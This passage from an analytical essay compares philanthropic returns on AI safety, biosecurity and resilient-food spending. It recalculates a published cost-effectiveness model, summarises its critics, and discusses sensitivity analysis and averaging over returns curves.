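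Broi suggests that funders may need to save up or agree on a single project, instead of each always taking the best opportunity available. Saving is less attractive if transformative AI is close, so agreeing on a project looks like the better option for existential-risk funders. Broi concedes that uncontroversial examples of systemic projects are hard to find.

Concentrating spending can also be risky. In the model that Way and colleagues study, two technologies get cheaper as people invest in them. When this learning effect is strong, investing mostly in either one is better than dividing the money more evenly, but a small change in the estimates can move nearly the whole budget from one to the other. Investors who dislike risk do better to diversify. A donor who cares only about expected risk reduction doesn't have that reason to diversify, but should still worry about staking everything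 on an estimate of C that could be wrong by a factor of three.

*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) also provides evidence against concentration in research. Its finding concerns research funding in general and doesn't settle how to divide money between risks, but it is a reason to ask for evidence of increasing returns before acting on them.

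### Lasting increases or the start of an S-curve

Past results alone will rarely show whether returns will keep rising. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show that early data from an S-shaped curve reveal much about its initial growth but very little about where it will bend or level off. They construct curves that are identical until they reach half their final height, so even perfect measurements up to that point could not distinguish them. Their curves plot growth over time, but the same problem arises when the horizontal axis is spending.

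Fitted S-curves tend to err in the same way, placing the bend close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Forecasters who fitted such curves to oil production have repeatedly announced an imminent peak while production kept rising. So a fitted curve may suggest that returns are about to diminish whether or not they are. One reader of the AI safety headcount thought its 2025 figures already looked like an S-curve. The reply was that the count stopped in September and missed organisations founded later in the year.

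Knowing the mechanism behind a curve helps more than extra data points. In one simulation, Sandberg and colleagues used five noisy early measurements to estimate the ceiling of a curve, which was actually 1. Over 500 trials, the estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, though individual estimates could be much further off. For a returns curve, a user can ask what would eventually stop returns from increasing. DNA screening, for example, can't expand further once it covers every supplier. AI safety's early recruits may have been unusually willing to join, in which case the cost of attracting them is a poor guide to the cost of attracting others.

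*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that when production grows smoothly, it is hard to tell whether costs fall because of experience or simply with time. A sudden change in funding can separate the two. For example, the MacArthur Foundation's exit removed about 32% of nuclear philanthropy. If the field's yearly output is proportional to its yearly budget to the power 1.5, output should fall by about 44%. If returns diminish, it should fall by less than 32%. AI safety's rapid growth allows the opposite test: whether results grow faster than spending through several more doublings, including at new organisations. Both tests need a measure of results that tracks risk, because the number of staff or papers could rise quickly without any change in risk.

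## A published comparison: resilient foods against AI safety

Resilient foods are foods that people can produce with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar from plant fibre and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. They would matter most after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, when smoke or ash could block the sun for years and most harvests would fail. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares spending on preparing to produce these foods with spending on AI safety. In one version of its model, the next dollar does 400 times as much good in resilient foods as in AI safety, and in the other, 100 times as much.

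Three of the four authors are associated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that researches resilient foods and would gain if donors accepted the result. Two of the four had also published on AI safety. The paper is useful here because it gives nearly all of its inputs, so a reader can change them and see how the result changes.

### How the food side works

The model is a Monte Carlo simulation, so each uncertain input has a range instead of a single value. The computer draws one value from each range, calculates the good done per dollar, and repeats this 32,000 times. "Good" here means an increase in humanity's long-run potential, so preventing a 1% loss of that potential counts the same as preventing a 1% chance of extinction.

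David Denkenberger chose one set of inputs for food, the S-model, partly from a survey. Anders Sandberg chose the other, the E-model. The table shows their averages.

| Input | S-model | E-model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Chance per year of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-run potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
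| Share of that loss the programme prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Chance per year of a sudden 10% fall in food production | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-run potential lost in such a fall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss the programme prevents | 30% | 30% |

ALLFED sent the survey to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes, and eight replied. Four of the eight were affiliates of ALLFED, and two co-wrote the paper. The S-model's figures for lost potential, and for how much preparation would reduce that loss, come from the eight responses. Each run of the model uses one of them, chosen at random.

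The S-model's figure for nuclear war may be too low because it covers only war by mistake between the United States and Russia, and leaves out deliberate attacks and any war involving China. Both models subtract a little (about 4% in the S-model and 0.4% in the E-model) in case a backup food supply makes governments less careful about nuclear weapons.

The two models differ most on the smaller food shocks. One example in the survey question was a volcanic eruption like the one that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816. On average, respondents thought a shock of this size would destroy 13% of humanity's long-run potential, over 400 times Sandberg's figure.

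### How the AI side works

Both versions use the same AI submodel, which builds on earlier work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey.

1. It estimates AI risk in two ways. One multiplies total existential risk over a century (16% on average) by AI's share of it (26%). The other estimates AI risk directly, at 8%. With two thirds of the weight on the first method, the average is about 5.4%.
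2. It assumes that about 500 researchers will be working on safety by the time dangerous systems exist, and that doubling the total amount of work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. The range for this second figure is wide, from 0.1% to 10%.
3. Adding 500 researchers would therefore avert 3%, or 0.006% each on average. With logarithmic returns the first of them does about 1.4 times as much as the average one.
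4. Someone who joins now may draw in others, so the model counts each new researcher as 2.3.
5. A researcher costs $6 million over a whole career. Dividing by this gives the good done per dollar.

The paper describes the result as the value of AI safety "at the $3 billion margin", the cost of 500 careers at $6 million each. AI safety already had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. If the final number of careers is 1,000 instead of 500, each further researcher does half as much good and every ratio in favour of resilient foods doubles.

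### Where logarithmic returns enter

Logarithmic returns matter far more on the food side than on the AI side, where they only supply the factor of 1.4. The food inputs give the value of a whole programme, so the effects of the next dollar and the last dollar have to be calculated from that total using the logarithmic curve.

Denkenberger and colleagues put spending on resilient foods so far at under $1 million, mostly in volunteers' time. If returns are logarithmic and spending rises from S₀ to S₁, then

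value of the next dollar ÷ average value = (S₁ − S₀) ÷ (S₀ × ln(S₁/S₀))

Going from $1 million to $100 million gives 99 ÷ 4.6, or about 21, and the last dollar does about a fifth as much good as the average dollar. Going from $1 million to $40 million, the average cost in the E-model, gives about 11, and the last dollar does about a quarter as much good as the average dollar.

The preprint's text contradicts this, stating that the next dollar does 5 times as much good as the average dollar in the S-model and 3 times as much in the E-model. The preprint's table of results implies 20 and 10, which match the formula. The text's figures may instead be the average dollar's advantage over the last dollar. The preprint's abstract also gives slightly higher confidence figures than the table, whereas the published version's abstract agrees with the table. The figures below come from the table.

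| Which food dollar | S-model: food ÷ AI | Chance that food is better | E-model: food ÷ AI | Chance that food is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100-millionth | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |
| Average over the programme | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| The next one | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |

In the E-model, the "100-millionth" dollar is actually the last dollar of a programme that costs about $40 million. At the true 100-millionth dollar, Sandberg's next-dollar ratio of 100 would fall to 1, making resilient foods equal to AI safety.

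### Risk, tractability and spending

The formula r × ε / S shows where food's advantage comes from. In it, r is the expected loss of long-run potential over the period each side covers. For food, ε is the share of the loss that the programme prevents, divided by the logarithm of its cost in millions. For AI safety, ε is 3% ÷ ln 2. The table below is not in the paper, but its figures follow from the paper's average inputs.

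| | Food, S-model | Food, E-model | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk (r) | 12.8% | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| Tractability (ε) | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Money spent (S) | $1 million | $1 million | $3 billion |

The three tractabilities are similar, so food's lead comes almost entirely from a spending gap of 3,000, which is far wider than any gap between AI safety and biosecurity.

In the S-model, food shocks are also more than twice as large a risk as AI. About 7.8 of the 12.8 percentage points of food-shock risk come from the 10% shortfalls. A reader who doubts that an event like the one in 1816 could cost humanity an eighth of its future can drop that term, which lowers the next-dollar ratio from 400 to about 160. Elsewhere the paper says that AI is the more important of the two risks, which is true of Sandberg's inputs but not of the survey's.

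Putting these averages into the formula, and counting each AI researcher as 2.3, gives next-dollar ratios of about 5,000 and 800. These are roughly ten times the published ratios, probably because of the AI estimates. In the E-model, the published ratio of 10 for the average food dollar implies that an AI dollar adds about 2 parts in 100 billion to humanity's potential on average. But the paper's 95th percentile for an AI dollar is 1 part in 100 billion. The average can be above the 95th percentile only if a few of the 32,000 samples are enormous.

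The likely source is the number of AI safety researchers, which the model draws from a normal distribution with a 5th percentile of 90 and a 95th percentile of 1,000. Unless the software cuts this distribution off, about one draw in 40 is below zero and others are just above it. Dividing by a number close to zero makes the estimated value of a single researcher extremely large.

Denkenberger and colleagues warn that ratios of averages are sensitive to extreme values, and suggest relying more on the probability that food is better, which extreme samples hardly affect. But an option can be better in most cases and still do less good on average, so a donor who wants to do the most expected good needs the ratio of averages, calculated without samples that make no sense. The published ratios probably understate how strongly the paper's inputs favour food, so a recalculation that starts from them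 is likely to err in AI safety's favour.

### Raising the AI risk

To test their result, Denkenberger and colleagues moved food inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until the next dollar was better spent on AI safety. This took three changes in the S-model and five in the E-model. They did not vary the AI inputs. The obvious one to vary is the 5.4% risk, since many people who work on AI safety would put it much higher. Cotra's range, for example, is 20–30%.

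Raising AI risk from 5.4% to 25% divides every ratio by about 4.6. This recalculation and those that follow are not in the paper.

| Which food dollar | S-model, AI risk 5.4% | E-model, AI risk 5.4% | S-model, AI risk 25% | E-model, AI risk 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100-millionth | 6 | 4 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Average over the programme | 20 | 10 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| The next one | 400 | 100 | 87 | 22 |

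At the higher risk, the next dollar for resilient foods still does far more good than a dollar for AI safety, but the last dollar of the programme does about the same amount. Someone who accepts the other inputs should therefore fund resilient foods first and expect to stop short of $100 million.

The calculation keeps the assumption that doubling safety work averts 3% of the bad outcomes. People who think AI risk is 25% because alignment is very hard might choose a lower figure, which would raise the ratios in favour of food. People who think the field is making good progress might choose 10%, the top of the paper's range. Using 10% instead of the 3% average would divide the ratios again by a little over three. The next dollar spent on food would then be about 26 times as valuable as the next dollar spent on AI safety in the S-model, and about 7 times as valuable in the E-model.

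### Changing what people have already spent

The next-dollar ratios depend heavily on the estimate that resilient foods have received only $1 million. The table shows the ratios for larger totals, still on a logarithmic curve.

| Already spent on food | S-model, AI risk 5.4% | E-model, AI risk 5.4% | S-model, AI risk 25% | E-model, AI risk 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 400 | 100 | 87 | 22 |
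| $4 million | 100 | 25 | 22 | 5.4 |
| $30 million | 13 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| $100 million | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The second row adds a grant of about $3 million that Open Philanthropy had given to a Penn State University team working on emergency food supplies, according to Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun*, a quick 2022 study of resilient-food pilot projects. Adding this grant cuts the ratios to a quarter of their previous values.

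The third row includes commercial work. Companies already grow mushrooms and make protein from gas-eating bacteria, and Denkenberger and colleagues say in a footnote that the relevant spending could easily reach tens of millions of dollars. They leave this spending out of the next-dollar figure because companies have not done the cheapest and most useful work, such as making sure national leaders know these foods exist. This is reasonable if the next dollar pays for such work. For a donor whose money would go to developing a production process, a figure closer to $30 million would be more appropriate.

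AI safety will also probably receive much more than the assumed $3 billion before the most dangerous systems arrive, since funders expect to give the field $1.85 billion in 2026 alone. If the total reaches $30 billion, every ratio in the table is ten times higher. At an AI risk of 25%, the next dollar for resilient foods is then more cost-effective than the next dollar for AI safety in both models, even if resilient foods have already received $100 million.

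Earlier artificial general intelligence (AGI) would instead lower the next-dollar ratio. The S-model assumes that preparation stays useful for 20 years and the E-model assumes 75, though Denkenberger and colleagues recognise that AGI would cut this short. If AGI arrives after six years, the ratio falls from 400 to 120 in the S-model and from 100 to 8 in the E-model. If AI risk is also 25%, the ratios fall to 26 and 1.7. The E-model's ratio falls by a larger proportion because most of its benefit comes from later years.

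### Changing the returns curve

The paper uses logarithmic returns throughout. In the next table, AI risk is 5.4% and the food programme as a whole does the same amount of good in every row. Only the returns exponent η changes. A higher η means that the early dollars account for a larger share of that good. The same exponent applies to AI safety, but there it changes the value of a dollar by less than a factor of 1.5.

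| η | Next food dollar, S-model | Next, E-model | Last food dollar, S-model | Last, E-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 29 | 14 | 29 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 130 | 44 | 13 | 6.9 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 430 | 110 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 930 | 200 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 290 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The table uses a single cost for each programme instead of a range, so the logarithmic row differs slightly from the published results.

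For the next dollar, resilient foods rank ahead of AI safety at every exponent in the table. Even with linear returns and a 25% AI risk, food leads by a factor of about 6 in the S-model and 3 in the E-model. Its lead is much less secure for the last dollar. At the lower AI risk, the last dollar spent on food does less good than one spent on AI safety once η reaches about 1.5. At 25%, food is already slightly behind in both models under logarithmic returns.

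These results rely on the paper's estimate of what the whole programme would achieve. Without that estimate, a user could assume that both fields share the same curve and apply the earlier rule, which gives the threshold for η as ln(risk ratio) ÷ ln(spending gap). Ord's estimates put AI risk at 100 times nuclear risk. With a spending gap of 3,000, an extra dollar does more good in resilient foods if η is above about 0.58. A gap this wide can outweigh even a very unfavourable risk ratio if returns diminish reasonably fast.

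### The evaluators' objections

In 2023 The Unjournal, which pays for public evaluations of research instead of publishing papers itself, released three evaluations of the paper. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, gave it 40 out of 100 overall. Anca Hanea, who studies how to combine expert judgements, gave it 80, and the political scientist Scott Janzwood gave it 65. Janzwood disclosed that he was friends with Sandberg and did not rate the methods.

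Bates raised the objection that matters most for the returns curve. In Bates's evaluation of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, it was "very surprising" that the paper never tried another relationship between funding and value, when the whole result depended on it. Bates also thought that the model contradicted itself. The survey had asked what about $100 million of work would achieve, as if the money bought an invention. If so, the first dollar achieves nothing, and neither does any other until the 86-millionth, which delivers the entire benefit. ($86 million was Bates's figure for the programme's cost.)

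On that reading, resilient foods need a critical mass of funding, and the ratio for the next dollar drops from 400 to zero. A funder who could pay for the whole programme would still get its average value, which is 20 times that of AI safety in the S-model and 10 times in the E-model. These ratios fall to 4.3 and 2.2 if AI risk is 25%. A small donor would do better to give to AI safety unless others had agreed to fund the rest of the programme.

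Denkenberger and colleagues answered in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* (2023) that the programme consists of separate pieces. They wrote that early research costs little and makes success more likely, and that in the previous year they had made progress in identifying the foods that were cheapest and could feed the most people. This is a good answer for research and planning, but a weaker one for a pilot factory, which produces no food until it is finished.

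Bates also called it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent about 40% of the damage from a full-scale nuclear war. The cost estimate seemed to assume that once someone had invented the food, spreading the knowledge and finding the raw materials would cost almost nothing, and that transport would survive the war. The response conceded that the figure was probably too low and said the authors had since raised it, but did not give the new one.

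How much this concession matters depends on the returns curve. Suppose the programme costs five times as much as the paper assumed and achieves the same result. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar loses only about 30% of its value, because the extra cost mostly reduces the value of later dollars. If nothing works until the programme is complete, the average value per dollar falls by a factor of five. The whole programme is then four times as cost-effective as AI safety in the S-model and twice as cost-effective in the E-model, but less cost-effective in both if AI risk is 25%.

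Bates also raised objections about the inputs. The E-model is in effect a second survey with one respondent, who was also an author, so agreement between the two models is weak evidence that either is right. According to the response, Sandberg had not seen the S-model's inputs before choosing his own. Bates suggested rerunning the S-model without the answers from people connected to ALLFED, which would be an easy check. Bates also thought the robustness test was too generous. It never moved an input beyond the 5th or 95th percentile, and eight survey answers are too few to locate those percentiles with confidence.

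Companies might also do some of this work anyway. Bates argued that if resilient foods would be cheap enough to help poor people during a 10% shortfall, whoever could make them would earn large profits, and a donor might only be paying for something the market would provide. This argument applies less to a nuclear winter, since few companies plan for one.

Bates also worried about using AI safety as the yardstick, because a mediocre case for food could look excellent next to a poor case for AI. Denkenberger and colleagues said that they wanted to attract money to food, not to take it from AI safety. They also cited an estimate that Open Philanthropy's last dollar reduces existential risk by 0.05 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per $1 billion. The median AI dollar in their model reduces it by about 4 basis points per $1 billion, so by this standard, at least, the AI side of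 the model is not unusually weak.

Hanea (2023), in *Evaluation 2*, made the related point that the paper varies its inputs but never the way it connects them. For example, it treats nuclear war and AI as independent. According to the response, they would indeed interact in many ways, since a war could destroy chip factories or push armies towards autonomous weapons, but modelling this was too large a task for the paper. Janzwood (2023), in *Evaluation 3*, considered the model an important contribution but worried that a policymaker would read "84% confidence" as a frequency from some experiment, when it comes from combining expert opinions.

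Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient food on the basis of this paper alone. That seems right for a budget of $100 million, where assuming a different cost, returns curve or AI risk changes the answer. It is less convincing for the first few million dollars, if that is enough to fund useful work.

### The companion paper on losing electricity

The same four authors had already applied this method to a different disaster, the loss of electricity over large areas. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) considers solar storms, cyberattacks, severe pandemics and nuclear weapons exploded high in the atmosphere, any of which could cause such a loss. The proposed preparations include a backup network of shortwave radios, plans for moving people to food and water,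 and instructions for farming with hand tools and animals. They would cost about $30 million in the first model and $50 million in the second.

Some of the first model's inputs came from a poll of the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference, taken after a presentation on the subject. Sandberg supplied the second model. A pre-publication version of the paper gives the ratios.

| Which dollar for electricity loss | Poll model: ratio to AI | Sandberg's model: ratio to AI |
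|---|---|---|
| The last one of the programme | 20 | 0.05 |
| Average over the programme | 100 | 0.2 |
| The next one | 5,000 | 20 |

The two models' results differ by a factor of several hundred. The poll respondents thought $30 million would prevent 40% of the long-term damage from a global loss of industry, while Sandberg thought his more expensive programme would prevent only 3%. In Sandberg's model, AI safety is clearly the better use of the full $50 million.

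In both models, the next dollar spent on this work does more good than one spent on AI safety, because the authors estimate that this work has received only $100,000, a tenth of the figure for resilient foods. If the true figure were $1 million, Sandberg's ratio of 20 would fall to 2. At $2 million the two would tie, so one research grant can change the comparison in a field this small.

In Sandberg's model, the two ways of reporting a result also give opposite rankings. The average dollar spent on electricity loss does 0.2 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety, yet it does more good in about 76% of the samples. The AI estimates have a long upper tail, so AI safety usually does less good but occasionally does vastly more. Reporting only the 76% would make the electricity-loss programme look like the better choice.

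### A sceptical estimate and a dispute in 2026

Marie Buhl's study for Rethink Priorities gives an estimate from outside ALLFED. It covers pilot projects costing $10–100 million in total that would test how quickly people could increase production of foods such as seaweed or leaf protein. Buhl put the cost of reducing existential risk at about $260 million per 0.01 percentage points, with a 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. Buhl describes the estimate as very rough, based on about 10 hours' work and another 5–10 hours of revision after comments from ALLFED staff.

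Buhl reckons that ALLFED's own estimates are about 100 times more favourable. The largest disagreement is about what happens after a full-scale nuclear war. Buhl puts the chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe at between 0.12% and 2%, while the S-model's range for the long-run potential lost is 1% to 90%. Buhl considered mainly food shortages, whereas ALLFED's respondents may have considered every effect of a war. Buhl also left out the 10% shortfalls and was somewhat less optimistic about how much such a project could achieve.

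This disagreement is about r. Buhl put existential risk from nuclear war this century at about 0.18%, while Sandberg's inputs imply 2.6% over a similar period. Using Buhl's figure in the E-model lowers the next-dollar ratio from 100 to about 7. If AI risk is also set at 25%, the ratio falls to 1.5, and a second research grant would push it below 1.

A 2026 analysis used AI models to estimate how much good donations to many causes would do. It started from Buhl's figure but assumed that a further donation to a resilient-food organisation would reduce risk by only a third as much per dollar as Buhl's pilot programme, because Buhl's work was preliminary and described a large hypothetical project rather than a donation to an existing organisation. Denkenberger replied that the adjustment should have been upward. He argued that ALLFED had received little money, so a further dollar should do more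 good than the average dollar of a much larger programme. He added that ALLFED was now running cheaper pilots, such as growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions, which he expected to have a similar impact.

Denkenberger's argument has merit if returns are logarithmic. If the field has spent $5 million and Buhl's programme would cost another $30 million, the next dollar does about three times as much good as the programme's average dollar. But a small budget doesn't remove the discount for weak evidence, so both adjustments can apply, and in this example they cancel.

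The choice determines whether resilient foods or AI safety is more cost-effective. Buhl's estimate works out to $2.6 million per one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk, and the 2026 analysis's figure for AI safety was $1.2 million.

| Adjustment to Buhl's estimate | Cost per one-in-a-million reduction | Better use of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| A third as effective, as in the 2026 analysis | $7.8 million | AI safety, by 6.5 |
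| None, or both adjustments together | $2.6 million | AI safety, by 2.2 |
| Three times as effective, for the small budget alone | about $0.85 million | Food, by 1.4 |

Denkenberger agreed the published next-dollar figures were out of date, because people had spent more on resilient foods since the papers came out. He still thought the comparison for a programme of several hundred million dollars had not changed much. He expected AI safety to receive far more than the $3 billion in the papers, and thought the war in Ukraine and advances in AI had raised the yearly risk of nuclear war. But if advanced AI comes sooner and ends the nuclear danger, a food programme would have fewer years in which it could help.

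## Testing how much the ranking depends on the assumptions

The ranking in the resilient-foods comparison reversed when a reader changed the programme's cost, its returns curve or the size of AI risk. Any ranking of AI safety against another field needs the same test. The user first works out how far each input must move to reverse the ranking, then changes the inputs one at a time, then together, and finally compares different returns curves.

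Health economists routinely search for break-even values. *Health Economic Assessment*, a methods primer, calls this threshold analysis. It distinguishes one-way analysis, in which a single input changes, from multi-way analysis, in which several change at once.

### Break-even values and single changes

Suppose the risk ratio is 10, the spending gap is 5.4 (as in Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants), the fields are equally tractable and returns are logarithmic. A dollar spent on AI safety then does 1.9 times as much good as one spent on biosecurity. For each input, the table shows the value that would make the two equally good, and how the result changes when only that input varies across a plausible range.

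| Input | Starting value | Break-even value | Range tried | AI dollar ÷ biosecurity dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 10 | 5.4 | 3 to 38 | 0.6 to 7.0 |
| Spending gap | 5.4 | 10 | 1.7 to 13 | 5.9 to 0.8 |
| Biosecurity's tractability ÷ AI safety's | 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 to 2.2 | 3.7 to 0.8 |
| Returns exponent η | 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 to 1.2 | 4.3 to 1.3 |

The risk ratios come from published estimates of extinction or existential risk, and the exponents come from data on other kinds of research. The spending gap of 13 includes the hypothetical spending on safety teams in AI companies, while the gap of 1.7 uses a broad but discounted count of biosecurity spending. The tractability range is the least well supported. Its lower end is a guess, and its upper end assumes that Snyder-Beattie's plan would halve the worst biological risks for ten times present spending.

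A change in the risk figures, the spending count or tractability can reverse the ranking by itself. A change in the exponent η can do so only if returns diminish faster than most of the research data suggest. A defense of the AI-first ranking should therefore focus more on the first three inputs than on whether η is 0.9 or 1.1.

### Changing several inputs at once

One-way tests, which change one input at a time, make a result look sturdier than it is. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, reviewed highly cited papers from many disciplines and found that a large share left most combinations of inputs untried. They illustrate the problem for three inputs with a cube, where each side is the range of one input and the centre is the starting case. One-way tests reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so all the points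 tried lie within a sphere that fills about half the cube. The equivalent sphere fills about 31% of the space with the four inputs above, and only 0.25% with ten.

The corners matter here. In the one-way tests, AI safety leads by at most 7.0 and biosecurity by at most 1.8. If every input takes the value in its range that most favours AI safety, AI safety leads by 58. If they all favour biosecurity, biosecurity leads by 16. (When η is not 1, the tractability ratio in these calculations is the ratio the fields would have at equal spending.)

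Few people would believe either extreme combination of assumptions, so it helps to know how often AI safety comes out ahead across the full ranges. If each range is a 90% interval, with a normal distribution for the exponent η, lognormal distributions for the other three inputs, and all four varying independently, AI safety comes out ahead in about 82% of cases, with a median lead of 2.7. The risk ratio accounts for about half of the variance in the logarithm of the lead, the spending gap for 23%, tractability for 17% and η for 9%. This is a sensitivity analysis in the sense used by Saltelli and colleagues, and each share indicates how much the uncertainty would shrink if that input were known exactly.

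Independence is a questionable assumption, though. People who think alignment is very hard tend to estimate high AI risk and low AI tractability, which partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.5 between the risk ratio and biosecurity's relative tractability, the spread narrows and AI safety leads in about 86% of cases. Other outlooks shift several inputs in favour of the same field. A sceptic about biosecurity may estimate a lower biological risk, consider the field less tractable and count more government money as relevant. Running the calculation once for each outlook is therefore a useful addition to drawing numbers at random.

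Saltelli and colleagues warn that a fair test may produce an inconveniently wide range of results, which can tempt analysts to adjust the input ranges until the answer looks better. Writing down the input ranges before running the calculation guards against this.

### The joint grid

One table can show the risk ratio, the spending gap and the exponent η. If both fields follow the same returns curve and the risk ratio is 10, an AI dollar does 10 × gap^(−η) times as much good as a biosecurity dollar.

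| η | Gap of 3 | Gap of 10 | Gap of 30 | Gap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 3.3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Each entry for any other risk ratio equals the entry shown multiplied by that ratio and divided by 10. AI safety is ahead in one of the twelve cells at a risk ratio of 3, in five at 10 and in seven at 30.

At a gap of 3, the choice of curve hardly matters, and the risk ratio decides the ranking. AI safety leads in every row, and raising η from 0.5 to 1.5 cuts its lead by only a factor of 3. At a gap of 100, the same increase in η changes the result by a factor of 100, so a better estimate of the curve is more useful than a better estimate of the risks.

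Raising η by half a point divides AI's lead by the square root of the gap. At a gap of about 9, this has the same effect as a threefold error in the risk ratio, and at larger gaps it has a greater effect. Coefficient Giving's gap is 5.4, which is consistent with the risk ratio's large share of the variance.

Errors in estimating spending matter more towards the bottom of the grid, where returns diminish faster. Tripling the spending gap divides AI's lead by 1.7 when η is 0.5, by 3 when returns are logarithmic and by 5.2 when η is 1.5. A user who believes returns diminish quickly should therefore take more care over the spending estimates than over the risk figures.

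If a user counts enough biosecurity money to bring the gap below 1, AI safety becomes the smaller field, and a higher η increases its lead. A user who has estimated ε separately for each field at its present size needs only the grid's logarithmic row, multiplied by the ratio of AI safety's tractability to biosecurity's.

### Averaging over different curves

Varying the numbers in a formula doesn't test whether the formula itself is right. *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development*, a modelling glossary, calls this kind of doubt about a model's form structural uncertainty and recommends comparing models with different structures. *Strategies to identify individuals with monogenic diabetes*, an economic evaluation of ways to find people with a rare form of diabetes, planned a probabilistic analysis, which draws a model's inputs at random, but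 dropped it because it could not capture the main structural uncertainties and would have been misleading.

In the comparison of AI safety and biosecurity, the structural assumption is the returns curve. Someone who can't choose between curves should give each a weight, use those weights to average the marginal value of a dollar spent on AI safety, and do the same for biosecurity before comparing the two averages.

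Averaging the ratios instead of the marginal values can give contradictory rankings. In the running example, if we know roughly how much money each problem needs, either AI safety or biosecurity can come out ahead by a factor of 70, depending on the thresholds. Suppose a user gives those two views equal weight. The average of 70 and 1/70 is about 35, so AI safety seems to lead by a factor of 35. But if the user divides biosecurity's value by AI safety's instead, biosecurity seems to lead by the same factor. Averaging the marginal values gives the same result for both fields, about 0.0064 percentage points of risk removed per $1 million.

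Philosophers call this problem the two-envelope paradox. One envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and someone picks envelope A at random. Envelope B is equally likely to hold twice or half as much as A, so on average it seems to hold 1.25 times as much. But someone holding B could use the same argument to prefer A. *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans, 2025) shows that the average ratio of B to A is 1.25, but that it is a mistake to choose between the envelopes using this ratio. The valid rule is to compare the average amount in B with the average amount in A.

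Ackermans also gives a condition under which it is safe to measure both options in a shared unit. Within each case, both options must be worth a fixed number of units, and the expected value of the unit must be the same in every case. The total in the two envelopes meets this condition, but the amount in envelope A doesn't, because A holds more on average when it is the larger one. A percentage point of existential risk meets it if all such points are equally bad, but a "biosecurity dollar" doesn't, because in the example above it does 70 times as much good on one view as on the other.

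The next table applies the rule to five curves with made-up weights. Spending is $500 million on AI safety and $50 million on biosecurity. Each value is the percentage points of risk that another $1 million would remove.

| Curve | Weight | AI safety | Biosecurity | AI ÷ biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 50% | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1 |
| Each problem needs about $1 billion | 20% | 0.0126 | 0.00018 | 70 |
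| AI needs about $10 billion, biosecurity $100 million | 10% | 0.00018 | 0.0126 | 1/70 |
| η = 0.5 | 10% | 0.004 | 0.0013 | 3.2 |
| η = 1.5 | 10% | 0.004 | 0.0126 | 0.3 |
| Weighted average | | 0.0053 | 0.0047 | 1.1 |

A dollar spent on AI safety does about 14% more good on average than a dollar spent on biosecurity. Averaging the ratios in the last column would put AI safety ahead by 15, and averaging the inverted ratios would put biosecurity ahead by 8.

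A curve that makes money look very effective has a disproportionate effect on the weighted average. For example, the second row has a weight of 20% but supplies nearly half of AI safety's average. If the user decides that nobody knows the cost of solving alignment that precisely and moves the 20% to the logarithmic curve, biosecurity leads by a factor of 1.5.

The last two curves contain a subtler version of the envelope trap. An exponent fixes only the ratio between the fields' tractabilities, so the user also has to set the tractability of one field. The table uses 0.1 for AI and derives biosecurity's value from that. Using 0.1 for biosecurity instead would raise AI's overall lead from 14% to about 45%. Neither choice is neutral, and a user who has evidence about what money achieves in one of the fields should set that field's tractability and derive the other from it.

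The same table can show whether more research on which curve is right would be worthwhile. Briggs, Weinstein and colleagues, in *Model Parameter Estimation and Uncertainty*, recommend reporting the expected value of perfect information, which is how much better a decision-maker would do by learning the truth before choosing. A donor who has to choose now would pick AI safety and expect 0.0053 points per $1 million. A donor who first learned which curve was right would switch to biosecurity on two of the five curves and expect about 0.0074, or 40% more. If marginal values stayed constant over the whole budget, it would be worth spending up to 28% of that budget to learn the right curve. Real research is worth less because it gives only partial answers. The largest gain comes from finding out whether about $100 million would deal with most of the biological risk, which suggests researching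 that question first.

### When low spending is a warning

So far the spending gap has counted in biosecurity's favour whenever returns diminish. But a field may be small because informed people looked at it and found little worth funding. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* models this problem.

In the model, each cause has logarithmic returns, and its importance and tractability have two parts. The donor can see one part, p, but not the other, u. Writing n for neglectedness, which is 1 divided by spending,

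marginal value = (p + u) × n

The donor doesn't know u and has to use its expected value, given what the donor can see:

expected marginal value = (p + E[u | n, p]) × n

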